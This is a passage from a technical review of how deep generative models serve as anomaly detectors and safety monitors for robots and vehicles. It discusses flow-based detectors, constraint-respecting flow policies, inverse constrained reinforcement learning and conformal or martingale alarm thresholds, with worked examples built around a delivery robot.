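Training fits the flow, the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ together by maximum likelihood. If it succeeds, the differences $z_t - \mu_t$ on normal data are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

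The detector collects these differences over a window of $w$ steps and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and the expected one. For the stationary robot, suppose the window gives 64 differences in a single latent coordinate, all practically zero. Each has nearly the highest possible likelihood, but a normal sample would be spread out around zero. The sample's cumulative distribution jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, where that of the normal distribution is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. This exceeds the critical value for 64 draws at the 5% level, which is about 0.17. Baumgartner and colleagues use a version of the test for several dimensions, whose critical value also depends on the number of samples, so the operator can set a threshold without labelled faults.

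That critical value is only valid if training has worked. Baumgartner and colleagues check this by applying the same test to the training data. A flow can fail this check if, for instance, it has too many layers or uses too long a window of earlier observations. Passing shows that normal data follow the prescribed course, but not that faults will depart from it. *The Signal in the Noise* also tests goodness of fit in the noise space of continuous flows. It mentions an earlier detector that relies on diffusion models mapping even samples unlike the training data to approximately Gaussian noise. A test on the noise alone could miss such samples.

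In a synthetic test, Baumgartner and colleagues changed the frequency or amplitude of a four-dimensional signal in three places. With the threshold at the highest value seen in training, the negative log-likelihood detected only one of the changes, while the new test detected all three. They also measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes how many alarms are correct and how many anomalous steps they cover. The new test's score depended heavily on the window length. It was 0.821 with 64 steps, above the likelihood's 0.788, but fell to 0.745 with 100 steps and 0.583 with 200.

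The likelihood performs better on real recordings. The next table uses a variant of the same measure that tolerates small timing errors. Both scores come from the same trained flows, so only the scoring rule differs.

| Dataset | Sequences that pass the training check | Likelihood | Latent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 100% | 0.939 | 0.819 |
| NEK | 88% | 0.737 | 0.700 |
| TODS | 85% | 0.603 | 0.485 |
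| IOPS | 13% | 0.335 | 0.187 |
| MITDB | 0% | 0.193 | 0.163 |

Over the single-signal part of the TSB-AD benchmark, from which these datasets come, the likelihood averaged 0.41, the latent test 0.34 and principal component analysis 0.42. Failed training can't fully explain the latent test's lower score, because the test also scores below the likelihood on Stock, where every sequence passed the check. Baumgartner and colleagues suspect that the type of anomaly matters. The latent test suits lasting changes of pattern, but many real anomalies in these datasets are isolated spikes, which a likelihood detects at once and the test's 64-step window dilutes.

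The prescribed dynamics seem to help. On a set of real benchmarks, the latent test averaged 0.921 with them and 0.836 with a standard normal latent space, although results varied widely between sequences.

The window length is a serious obstacle for robots. Baumgartner and colleagues recommend a length on the order of $D^3$ steps for $D$ dimensions, which gives 64 steps for four dimensions. Applied literally to the feeding robot, which has 17 signals and 20 checks a second, the rule gives a window of 4,913 steps, or about four minutes, so the meal may end before the window is full. Testing a few dimensions at a time would shorten the window, but it would miss faults that show only in how the signals relate to each other, and running many tests raises the risk of false alarms.

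### Remedies on systems that act

Most of this evidence comes from settings in which nothing acts.

| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Typicality test | Images |
| Likelihood ratio, likelihood regret | Images |
| Complexity correction | Images |
| WAIC from an ensemble | Images |
| Likelihood on pretrained features | Images |
| Test of latent dynamics | Passive time series |

Some related methods have run on systems that take actions. COTD is an ensemble, but it does not use the variance of its networks' likelihoods. FAIL-Detect's results show that scoring image features together with the robot's state can be useful, but they do not show that using features removes the paradox.

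Unlike still images, trajectories include actions, which can also help with this problem. If the robot's computer keeps sending drive commands after the motors lose power, a model that takes the commands as input will predict movement, and the stationary robot will produce large errors. FoMo-FD's results on frozen camera images support this. The latent-dynamics flow could take commands as part of its context, but Baumgartner and colleagues have tested it only with past observations. Commands would not help if the policy were at fault and ordered the robot to stop in the middle of the corridor, because the model would then predict that the robot stands still.

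## Can a generative model detect the breaking of a safety constraint?

A detector that avoids every problem in the previous section could still be a poor safety monitor, because it measures how unusual a trajectory is and has no information about the safety constraint. How useful its alarms are depends on how often unusual trajectories are also unsafe. Designers can improve the detector by giving the model information about the constraint, which can come from a formula, labelled examples or an expert's behaviour.

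### Most alarms are false when violations are rare

Suppose 1% of the delivery robot's trips break the half-metre limit, and a detector flags 80% of those trips and 5% of the others. Of 10,000 trips, 100 break the limit, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are for trips that break the limit.

An alarm is 16 times as likely on a trip that breaks the limit as on a harmless one, so it raises the odds of a violation from 1:99 to 16:99. For half of the alarms to be violations at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%. AUROC doesn't show what share of alarms are false, because it doesn't depend on how common violations are. With the same detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, 64% of alarms would be violations if one trip in ten broke the limit, but only 1.6% if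 one in a thousand did.

Adding a second detector can help only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same two rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, 72% of the trips that both flag would be violations. But two density models would probably both flag the robot's detour around the painters, so the second detector should use other information, such as the measured distance to people.

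### When the log contains violations

The detection rate of 80% is optimistic if the training log contains similar violations. Suppose the score is the negative log density of the robot's smallest distance to a person during a trip. On most trips, this distance is normally distributed with a mean of 1.2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. On trips where the robot squeezes past the queue at the lift, the mean is 0.30 metres and the standard deviation is only 0.02 metres, because the gap is always about the same.

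| Training log | Score at 0.3 metres (violation) | Score at 1.8 metres (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| No squeezes past the lift | 4.21 | 1.71 |
| 5% squeezes past the lift | −0.01 | 1.77 |

In the second log, only one trip in twenty passes close to the lift, but those trips are so alike that their density is about six times that of a harmless trip with plenty of room. The detector therefore now ranks the violation as more normal than the harmless trip.

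Removing these trips before training requires measured distances, and anyone who has those can check them against the half-metre limit directly, without a density model. A density model is more useful for limits that nobody has written down or that the sensors cannot measure, but nobody has reliable labels for testing it on those limits.

### What Deep-Flow's evaluation can prove

Guillen-Perez faced this lack of labels when evaluating Deep-Flow, the flow-matching model of eight-second drives. The data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded urban and suburban driving, with 250,000 scenarios for training and 8,856 for validation. Guillen-Perez used two rules to identify safety events. One selected scenarios in which the recorded vehicle or another main road user braked harder than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. The other selected scenarios with yaw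 rates above 1.5 radians per second, or about 86 degrees per second.

Deep-Flow had an AUROC of 0.766 against these labels, while the hard-braking rule had 0.682. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the hard-braking rule helped define the labels. If the baseline was the same yes-or-no rule, it would produce no false positives, and its AUROC would be $(1 + d)/2$, where $d$ is the share of events it catches. A value of 0.682 would then mean that 36% of the events involved hard braking. Both rules together would have an AUROC of 1 by construction.

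In that case, the yaw rule supplied most of the events, and it is hard to know what they were. On a circle with a radius of 5 metres, about the tightest an ordinary car can drive, a yaw rate of 1.5 radians per second means a sideways acceleration of 11 m/s², which is more than normal tyres can hold. If the vehicle was a car, the event was probably either a skid or an error in the recorded heading. Deep-Flow scores only positions, so it would miss heading errors, and those misses would count against it. The braking rule can flag good driving, because hard braking is often the right response, for instance when a child runs into the road.

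The distribution of the scores suggests that Deep-Flow easily separates safety events from routine cruising but hardly separates them from normal driving in busy traffic. Normal drives formed two groups, one of simple manoeuvres with log-likelihoods around 165 and one of complex interactions around 55. The safety events were concentrated around 50. If 53% of normal drives were in the simple group, the score could rank safety events and complex normal drives in random order and still reach an AUROC of 0.766.

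No safety event had a log-likelihood above 130. Guillen-Perez calls this a "safety ceiling" and argues that safety events mathematically cannot exceed it. But the evidence comes from a limited set of events. If there were 100 events and none exceeded the threshold, up to about 3% of all such events could still do so. The stationary robot in the previous section was a fault with a very high likelihood. The threshold might still help decide which recordings to review last.

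Rule-based labels can only show that a score is related to what the rules measure, whereas a density model is meant to find what the rules miss. A perfect AUROC would only mean that the model reproduces two rules that fit into a few lines of code. A lower AUROC is ambiguous, because correctly flagging a slow but illegal U-turn counts as a false positive.

Guillen-Perez therefore also looked at low-likelihood drives that the rules had missed. These included illegal U-turns, vehicles crossing double yellow lines and aggressive cut-ins at constant speed. The five least likely drives in the validation set included sharp lane violations and cut corners at junctions. These examples are better evidence than the AUROC that the model can find violations nobody wrote a rule for, but they don't show how often it does. Guillen-Perez suggests using Deep-Flow to select the most relevant 0.1% of recordings,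 which would be about nine drives in this validation set. Reviewers would have to label all of these to estimate what share of such selections are violations, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many violations the model misses. If 1% of drives contained a violation, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten.

Deep-Flow may miss some violations because it takes the goal lane from the car's final position. A car that ends up in the wrong lane gets that lane as its goal, so the manoeuvre may look more expected than it should.

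### Filtering out harmless anomalies

Another way to handle false alarms is to use a second model to interpret each anomaly. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, built such a system for robots that learn from demonstrations. They point out that a fly landing on the table is an anomaly but no reason to stop the robot.

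FIDeL works in three stages. First, a pretrained image network turns each frame into features for many small patches, and FIDeL compares them with the mean and standard deviation of the same features in successful demonstrations. It matches each frame to the most similar moment in the demonstrations, so the robot may work faster or slower than the demonstrator did. Second, a threshold determines whether the difference is large enough to count as an anomaly. Third, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and outputs text) receives a description of the task, the current frame, the matching frame from a demonstration and a heatmap of the suspicious regions. It must then identify the anomaly and classify it as harmless or as a failure.

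Rolland and colleagues collected a dataset called BotFails, in which people steer a robot arm through ten domestic and industrial tasks such as pouring coffee and sorting screws. Some of the anomalies are harmless, such as a person walking past in the background, and others are failures, such as a spilled cup. The team also recorded a soldering task in which a learned policy controlled the arm. The table shows the AUROC of FIDeL's first stage and of four other scores for detecting all anomalies, including harmless ones.

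| Score | BotFails | Soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL's first stage | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| logpZO (length of the recovered noise) | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| logpO (density from a continuous flow) | 0.583 | 0.762 |
| Autoencoder (reconstruction error) | 0.499 | 0.811 |
| STAC (disagreement between successive plans) | – | 0.536 |

The generative scores do fairly well on the soldering task but poorly on the more varied BotFails, where the autoencoder performs at chance level. FIDeL outperforms them, and its first stage is not a deep generative model of the data. This suggests that good features and simple statistics can work better here than a flexible density model.

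These results concern anomalies, and the alarms are less accurate when only failures count. When Rolland and colleagues relabelled the harmless anomalies in the soldering task as normal, the share of normal frames that raised no alarm fell by 23%. Filtering the alarms with the vision-language model recovered much of this loss. FIDeL then detected 85.8% of the failure frames and raised no alarm on 74.8% of the other frames, although the filter also removed a few real failures.

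A quarter of the harmless frames therefore still caused an alarm. At these rates, if 1% of frames showed a failure, only about 3% of the flagged frames would be failures. Neighbouring frames often show the same event, so an operator would receive fewer separate alarms than flagged frames, but many would still be false.

The filter also can't find violations that the first stage misses. If the robot has squeezed past the queue at the lift in many demonstrations, the first stage will raise no alarm and the vision-language model will never receive the image. Limits that depend on history are also difficult to check. Rolland and colleagues mention tasks that require the robot to press buttons in a particular order, where a single frame can look correct even though the sequence is wrong. A cost budget has the same problem, since one frame does not show how many seconds the robot has already spent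 too close to people.

### Flows that produce permitted actions

If engineers can write a safety constraint as a formula, they can prevent many violations. In *action-constrained* reinforcement learning, the formula defines which actions are permitted in each state. For Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the permitted actions satisfy $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 0.05$. The traditional method is *projection*, in which a solver replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. This can be slow. It can also stall learning because many forbidden actions project to the same permitted one, so a small change to the policy may not change what the robot does.

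Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2024), in *FlowPG*, replaced most of the projection with a normalizing flow. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They sampled a large number of permitted actions. Drawing random actions and discarding the forbidden ones is wasteful, because only 3.93% of random actions are permitted in Reacher. They used a more efficient method that moves through the permitted region and treats its edge as a wall.
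2. They trained a flow made of coupling layers to map random points from a box, with every coordinate between −1 and 1, to permitted actions.
3. They let the policy choose a point in the box and used the flow to turn it into an action. If the action was still forbidden, a solver projected it.

The flow draws its noise from a box because the usual Gaussian noise is unbounded. With Gaussian noise, the flow mapped points far from the centre to forbidden actions, and the policy could choose those points.

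Given random points from the box, the flow produced permitted actions 99.98% of the time in Reacher, 97.25% in HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot) and 85.56% in a task that distributes 150 bikes among five stations. These figures do not measure how often a trained policy will choose a forbidden action, because a policy is trained to choose points that earn reward rather than random ones. In a later comparison on a HalfCheetah task, the actions FlowPG's policy produced before projection were forbidden in 61% of steps.

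Because a flow is invertible, a monitor could also use it to detect violations by mapping an action back through the flow and checking whether it lands in the box. In HalfCheetah, however, only 78% of the permitted actions do, so the monitor would wrongly flag the other 22%. Evaluating the constraint's formula is better because it gives the exact answer.

That later comparison comes from the same researchers. In *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025), they no longer need a collection of permitted actions. Their method, CV-Flows, measures by how much an action $a$ in state $s$ breaks its constraints. If the constraints have the form $g_i(a,s) \le 0$, the violation is

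$$\mathrm{CV}(a,s) = \sum_i \max\big(g_i(a,s),\, 0\big).$$

The target density is proportional to $e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{CV}(a,s)}$ with $\lambda = 1000$. It is the same for all permitted actions and falls steeply outside the limit. If the delivery robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second, a command of 1.001 has 37% of the density of a permitted command, and a command of 1.01 has 0.005%. Training adjusts the flow $f$ to minimize

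$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,\mathrm{CV}(f(z,s),s) - \log|\det J_f(z,s)|\big],$$

where $z$ is random noise and $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to $z$. The first term penalizes forbidden actions. The second rewards the flow for spreading its outputs out, since otherwise it could produce one permitted action over and over.

Some constraints apply to the next state, with no known formula for how the action affects that state. For these, Brahmanage and colleagues run a random policy and record the cost before and after each step. They then train a network to estimate how strongly each part of the action changes the cost, and use this estimate in place of the formula. CV-Flows therefore needs either a known constraint or a cost that can be measured during training.

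The table shows violations during training for some of the tasks. The last column gives the best result among three older methods that rely on a solver.

| Task | CV-Flows | FlowPG | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, limit above | 1.70% | 0.03% | 16.47% |
| Reacher, non-convex limit | 0.01% | 24.79% | 95.50% |
| HalfCheetah | 5.04% | 61.10% | 9.73% |
| Ball in three dimensions | 0.37% | 4.07% | 0.00% |
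| Spaceship in a corridor | 12.06% | 59.07% | 23.71% |
| Spaceship in an arena | 10.78% | 29.32% | 13.60% |

The first three rows count forbidden actions before projection, so these actions never reached the simulated robot. The last three count episodes that ended because the system broke its limit, so they are real violations. CV-Flows usually has the lowest count, but even with it, the spaceship in the corridor hit a wall in about one in eight training episodes. The difference probably comes from the learned estimate of the cost, because a flow can only be as accurate as the constraint it trains on. The solver has the same weakness, since it projects actions using the same estimate.

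### Writing the limit into the flow

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024) avoid this source of error by constructing the flow by hand. Suppose the delivery robot is 0.2 metres from a wall on its left and may move up to 1 metre to the right. The function $a' = 0.4 + 0.6\tanh(a)$ maps any number $a$ to a sideways move between −0.2 and 1, so the robot can't hit the wall, whatever the policy network outputs. The function is also invertible, so it can serve as one layer of a flow.

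Chaining such layers can enforce several constraints. In the test, a point had to reach a series of goals on a two-dimensional map without hitting obstacles or letting its battery fall below 20%. The first layer maps the action into a circle, which shrinks and moves towards the nearest charging station as the battery runs down. The second maps the result into a rectangle of collision-free moves. The order matters because only the last layer's constraint is guaranteed to hold. If no move satisfies both constraints, the point avoids the obstacle and lets the battery run down.

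This policy violated almost no constraints throughout training and learned the task about as fast as an unconstrained policy. Two other agents, which were penalized for violations, committed many early in training. However, the test covered only one simple environment and three training runs. The method so far handles only convex regions, such as rectangles and ellipsoids. It also needs an engineer who knows the limit and a map that contains every obstacle. The layer cannot protect a visitor who is missing from the map, so a separate monitor would still be useful.

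### Learning from unsafe examples

Safety constraints are often too hard to write as a formula. A household robot may drop a sponge but not a hot iron pot, and a full list of such rules would be very long. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) instead uses labelled examples to make *behaviour priors* safer. These are generative models that learn useful actions from old data, which helps a policy learn new tasks faster. Training a prior only on safe actions may not make it safe, because unsafe actions are then out of distribution, and a flow may give such inputs a high likelihood, as the previous section explained. On held-out data from a grasping task, Slack and colleagues found that PARROT, a flow-based prior, did give many unsafe actions a high likelihood.

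SAFER also trains on the unsafe actions, but it lowers their likelihood. A network reads the last few states $\Lambda$ and outputs a distribution over a latent variable $c$, which should capture what is dangerous in the current scene. A flow then models the action given the state and $c$. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s,c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s,c)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid \Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

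The second term has no upper limit. Lowering an unsafe density from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the term as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01, so training could keep lowering unsafe densities indefinitely, to the detriment of everything else. Slack and colleagues limit the size of each update and freeze the term if it starts to diverge.

During a new task, the policy chooses a point $z$ in the flow's noise space, and the flow turns it into an action. Points near the centre should give the safest actions, so SAFER allows only values of $z$ between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. It chooses $\eta$ from the labelled data so that at most a given share of the actions inside the range are unsafe (15% in the experiments). Slack and colleagues prove that some range contains only safe actions, but the proof assumes that the flow is trained optimally and that a safe action always exists.

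The tasks resemble the board game Operation. A simulated arm must lift an object out of a container, and every step in which it touches the container counts as a violation. The next table shows violations over 50,000 training steps and success rates for six tasks.

| Task | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER | Success, PARROT | Success, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,332 | 610 | 0.0% | 21.0% |
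| 2 | 307 | 51 | 12.8% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | 25.7% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 541 | 455 | 16.1% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 2,414 | 1,707 | 33.9% | 54.4% |
| 6 | 932 | 7 | 6.3% | 83.3% |

SAFER had fewer violations in every task, but in tasks 3 and 4 the difference was much smaller than the variation between training runs. In task 5, the arm still touched the container in 3.4% of the steps. PARROT had more violations than an agent without a prior in tasks 1, 5 and 6. That fits the argument about training only on safe data, but the agent without a prior almost never succeeded, so it may have had fewer violations only because it rarely got near the object.

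Slack and colleagues use SAFER to prevent violations, but a monitor could also raise an alarm whenever the flow gives an action a low likelihood. Unlike the density models in the earlier sections, this flow has learned something about the safety constraint. Training it requires a log with labelled violations, which someone has to collect or simulate, and there is little reason to expect good results on kinds of harm that the log does not contain.

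### Inferring the limit from an expert

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers an unknown constraint without unsafe examples. It assumes that an expert pursues a known reward while respecting the constraint, and infers the constraint from what the expert avoids. Suppose a person steers the delivery robot around a carpeted area on every trip, although crossing it would be faster. The detour reduces the reward, so there is probably a rule against driving on the carpet. The person never steers the robot into a disused storeroom either, but going there would bring no reward, so its absence from the log is not evidence of a rule. A density model gives both places the same high score, whereas knowing the reward makes it possible to tell them apart.

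*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) combines this idea with a normalizing flow, which first learns the density of the expert's states and actions. The method then alternates between training a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint and adjusting that constraint using the expert's data, the flow and all the policies so far. The constraint is a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state and action. In the carpet example, the first policy would drive straight across, and the adjustment should tighten the constraint against doing so. The method stops when the policy's behaviour is close enough to the expert's.

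The method produces a policy that should respect the constraint and a cost function that can score new trajectories, so it can be used both to prevent violations and to detect them. Its test environments range from small grids and simulated robots to lane changes based on recorded highway traffic.

The inferred constraints depend on what the expert does. If the demonstrations include the squeeze past the lift, the method will infer that the robot may pass people at 30 centimetres. Several constraints can also explain the same demonstrations. The expert may avoid the carpet itself or the place where it lies, because people often stand there, and these two rules require different routes once someone moves the carpet. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work on this identifiability problem and on Bayesian methods, which can express the uncertainty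 by assigning a probability to each possible constraint.

### Staying where the data are dense

Choosing actions with a high density isn't enough even to keep a robot in familiar situations. Suppose the robot is driving at full speed, five metres before a blind corner. Many logged trips were fast at this point, so continuing at full speed has a low anomaly score of 2. Braking is less common and scores 4. But if the robot continues, it will be going too fast to take the corner normally, and every action available to it will score at least 9. If it brakes, it can take the corner with scores no higher than 5.

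*Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) addresses this problem by combining a density model with an idea from control theory. Engineers use a *Lyapunov function* to prove that a controller keeps a system stable, and a Lyapunov density model has a similar role for keeping a system in distribution. In a simplified form, it replaces the score of an action with the worst score that the robot will have to accept later, provided that it chooses well from then on:

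$$G(s,a) = \max\Big(-\log p(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G(s',a')\Big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In the example, continuing has a value of at least 9 and braking has a value of 5, so a controller that keeps $G$ low will brake. The paper shows how to design controllers with a guarantee that they stay in distribution, where a plain density model would fail. The model has to learn $G$ from data, however, so it can make mistakes in unfamiliar situations too, and the paper analyses this source of error separately.

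This method needs only a log, without safety labels, and a way to learn how actions lead from one state to the next. It is meant for prevention, but $G$ could also serve as an early warning because it is already high on the straight, before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state. The method guards against leaving the log's distribution, so if the log contains the trips that squeeze past the lift, the controller can steer the robot into that gap as readily as down the main corridor.

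## How does a score become an alarm, and what can be guaranteed?

Any score needs a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. The simplest way to set one is to score a *calibration set* of normal trajectories held out from training and use a fixed percentile of those scores, such as the 95th. Using the training data instead would usually make the threshold too low, because a model tends to fit the trajectories it was trained on better than new ones.

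A percentile of a small calibration set is only an estimate, so new normal trips can exceed it more often than the designer intended. A *conformal threshold* provably corrects for this by slightly changing the rank of the calibration score used as the cutoff.

### The conformal threshold

Suppose the delivery robot's operator has 50 normal trips for calibration, computes one score for each, and will accept false alarms on 5% of normal trips. With $n$ calibration scores and a target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest score, where

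$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score.

The proof assumes that the new trip is *exchangeable* with the calibration trips, meaning every order of the 51 trips is equally probable. This is true, for instance, if the trips are independent and conditions stay the same. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks. It exceeds the 49th smallest calibration score only if it ranks 50th or 51st, so the probability of a false alarm is $2/51$, or 3.9%. With the 48th smallest score as the threshold, it would be $3/51$, or 5.9%. In general, the probability is $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, or possibly less if scores are tied, and the formula for $k$ keeps it at or below $\alpha$.

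The bound holds regardless of the quality of the score. A monitor that assigned each trip a random number would satisfy it, but would be no more likely to flag a faulty trip than a normal one.

A 5% false-alarm target requires at least 19 normal trips in the calibration set, and a 1% target requires at least 99. With only 18 trips, the next normal trip has a $1/19$ chance of scoring above all of them, which is more than 5%. Huang and colleagues used exactly 19 successful runs for each task of their surgical robot, so their threshold was the highest of the 19 scores.

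The guarantee is *marginal*, meaning that it holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected and all the normal trips that might follow. An operator has only one calibration set, which may give a threshold with a higher false-alarm rate than the guarantee states. With 19 calibration trips, there is a 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% and a 14% chance that it exceeds 10%. With 50 trips, these chances fall to 28% and 3%. The average can also hide differences between kinds of trip. If one trip in ten includes a lift ride, and 40% of those trips but no others cause a false alarm, the overall rate is 4%, which still satisfies the guarantee.

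Exchangeability also affects where the calibration data should come from. Huang and colleagues trained their detector on human demonstrations but calibrated it on runs by the robot's own policy. The policy's median scores were 2.2% to 8.4% lower than those of held-out demonstrations and varied less, so a threshold based on the demonstrations would probably have been too high and missed more failures. If the policy or the environment changes after calibration, the bound may no longer hold.

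### From single steps to whole trips

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step would interrupt about 99% of normal 500-step trips if the scores were independent ($1 - 0.99^{500} = 0.993$). To interrupt only 5% of them, the designer would need a rate of about 0.01% per step. A conformal threshold for that rate would require almost 10,000 exchangeable calibration scores. Twenty trips of 500 steps supply that many scores, but because scores within a trip are dependent, they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent scores.

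Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only the highest score from each calibration run. A new run raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the proof above applies to the whole run. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only the runs need to be exchangeable. The guarantee covers successful runs, because all the calibration runs were successful.

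The disadvantage of a constant threshold is that the most erratic part of the trip determines it. Suppose the delivery robot's score stays below 3 in the corridor but often reaches 12 near the lift, where people move unpredictably. The threshold must then be around 12, so a fault in the corridor that raises the score to 8 causes no alarm.

### A threshold that changes during the trip

FAIL-Detect, the system by Xu and colleagues, uses a threshold that varies with time. It divides the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group supplies the mean score $\mu_t$ at each step $t$ and a scale $s_t$, which can be constant or can reflect how far scores stray from the mean at that step. For each run $j$ in the second group, FAIL-Detect finds the largest scaled rise above the mean,

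$$D_j = \max_t \frac{z_{j,t} - \mu_t}{s_t},$$

where $z_{j,t}$ is the score. (The paper's appendix has $\mu_t - z_{j,t}$ in the numerator, which is probably a slip because an upper threshold has to limit rises.) The 95th percentile of these values becomes the width $h$, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds $\mu_t + h s_t$.

If the mean is 2 in the corridor and 8 near the lift, with scales of 0.5 and 2, then $h = 2$ gives thresholds of 3 and 12. The corridor fault with a score of 8 now causes an alarm. Each run still contributes a single number, $D_j$, so the ranking argument again bounds false alarms over the whole run.

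On the real robots, however, Xu and colleagues often had too few runs for their 5% target. They set the width using 12 to 23 successful runs, depending on the test. With 12 runs, even using the largest $D_j$ leaves a false-alarm probability of $1/13$, or 7.7%. The simulated tests of the flow-matching policy each used more than 500 runs, which was enough.

The band also compares runs at the same elapsed time, even if they have reached different points on the route. If a visitor delays the delivery robot by half a minute, its scores in the corridor will be compared with a threshold set for the area near the lift, and its scores near the lift with a threshold set for a later part of the route. Including runs with similar delays in the calibration set preserves the guarantee, but it widens the band and makes faults harder to detect.

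A time-varying threshold is not always better. When Huang and colleagues tried one on their wrist-camera detector, false alarms fell from 2.5% to zero, but the share of failures detected also fell, from 95.6% to 87.5%. For a detector that measures how widely the policy's possible actions scatter, the time-varying threshold raised false alarms from zero to 17.5% and lowered the share of failures detected from 29.4% to 10%.

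### Adding up weak evidence

Some faults raise every score a little without pushing any of them over the threshold. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) can detect these. It starts at zero and adds the amount by which each score $z_t$ exceeds an allowance $\delta$, but never falls below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \delta).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $\tau$. Suppose normal scores are about 2 but occasionally jump to 11. A threshold on single scores would have to be near 12 to avoid false alarms. With $\delta = 3$ and $\tau = 10$, one jump raises $S_t$ from 0 to 8, and normal scores then bring it back to 0. A fault that holds the score at 5 adds 2 per step and causes an alarm after six steps, although each score is well below 12.

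A *martingale test* adds up evidence differently. It first converts each score into a *p-value*, the share of calibration scores that are at least as high. For normal, exchangeable data, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an anomaly should produce many small ones. The test then works like a series of bets against the data being normal, starting with a capital of 1. Each p-value $p_i$ multiplies the capital by $\varepsilon p_i^{\varepsilon - 1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it.

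If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the average factor is 1, so the game is fair and the capital is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a standard result, the capital then has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20. An alarm set at 20 would therefore have at most a 5% chance of sounding falsely at any point in the robot's working life. Two p-values of 0.01 at the start would be enough to trigger it.

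*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies this test to a VAE. For each camera image, the VAE draws several latent variables and decodes each into a reconstruction. The test converts the squared error of each reconstruction into a p-value and combines the p-values into a martingale for that image. It averages the capital over all values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 instead of choosing one. A CUSUM then adds up the logarithms of the martingale over time, so that one odd image does not cause an alarm.

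The p-values of an image are not independent evidence, although Cai and Koutsoukos treat them as such. All the reconstructions come from the same image, so if the VAE handles that image badly, all its p-values will be small. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, ten p-values of 0.01 would multiply the capital by almost ten million, even if the image were harmless. Cai and Koutsoukos saw a mild version of this when a speed-limit sign came into view. The CUSUM makes such episodes tolerable, but Ville's inequality no longer applies. It would still not apply with one p-value per image, because successive images are also alike, and Cai and Koutsoukos note that a martingale over them would keep growing in normal conditions. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) also uses a martingale because a single p-value is not a robust test.

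Cai and Koutsoukos chose $\delta$ and $\tau$ by searching for settings with a short detection delay, which requires examples of the anomaly. They tested the detector on a simulated car approaching a stationary one at 90 to 100 km/h. A network estimated the distance from camera images, and a learned controller applied the brakes. The training data included light rain, and heavier rain counted as out of distribution. Across six settings, the VAE-based detector raised at most two false alarms in 108 normal runs and detected all 92 runs with heavier rain. The average delay was just under a second, during which a car at 95 km/h travels about 24 metres.

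These are good results for one kind of anomaly, but the low false-alarm rate was observed in the experiment and does not follow from the mathematics of the martingale.

### The guarantee that COTD claims

All the guarantees so far limit false alarms. Prashant and colleagues make a different claim for COTD, their detector made of five conditional VAEs. They write that its conformal step guarantees a *true-positive* rate of $1-\delta$, meaning that it detects at least that share of out-of-distribution transitions. (This $\delta$ is a confidence parameter and has nothing to do with the CUSUM allowance.)

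The procedure is short enough to check:

1. Collect the reconstruction errors of all the networks on normal transitions and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Take the error at the fraction $\delta$ of the list as the threshold.
3. For a new transition, compute one error per network.
4. Raise an alarm if none of these errors is below the threshold.

With a single network, 1,000 normal errors and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 50th smallest error. A new normal transition has about a 95% probability of an error at least this large, so the monitor would raise an alarm at nearly every step of a normal trip. With $\delta = 0.95$, it would raise an alarm on 5% of normal steps, but the claimed detection rate would be only 5%. Therefore, $\delta$ controls the false-alarm rate on normal data, which is about $1-\delta$.

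The claim about detection holds for one network if anomalies tend to have errors at least as large as those of normal transitions. But then it only means that the detector raises an alarm on anomalies at least as often as on normal data. A random number generator that raises an alarm 95% of the time also meets this standard, and it detects 95% of anomalies. Even the weak assumption about errors can fail, because autoencoders sometimes reconstruct faults more accurately than normal data.

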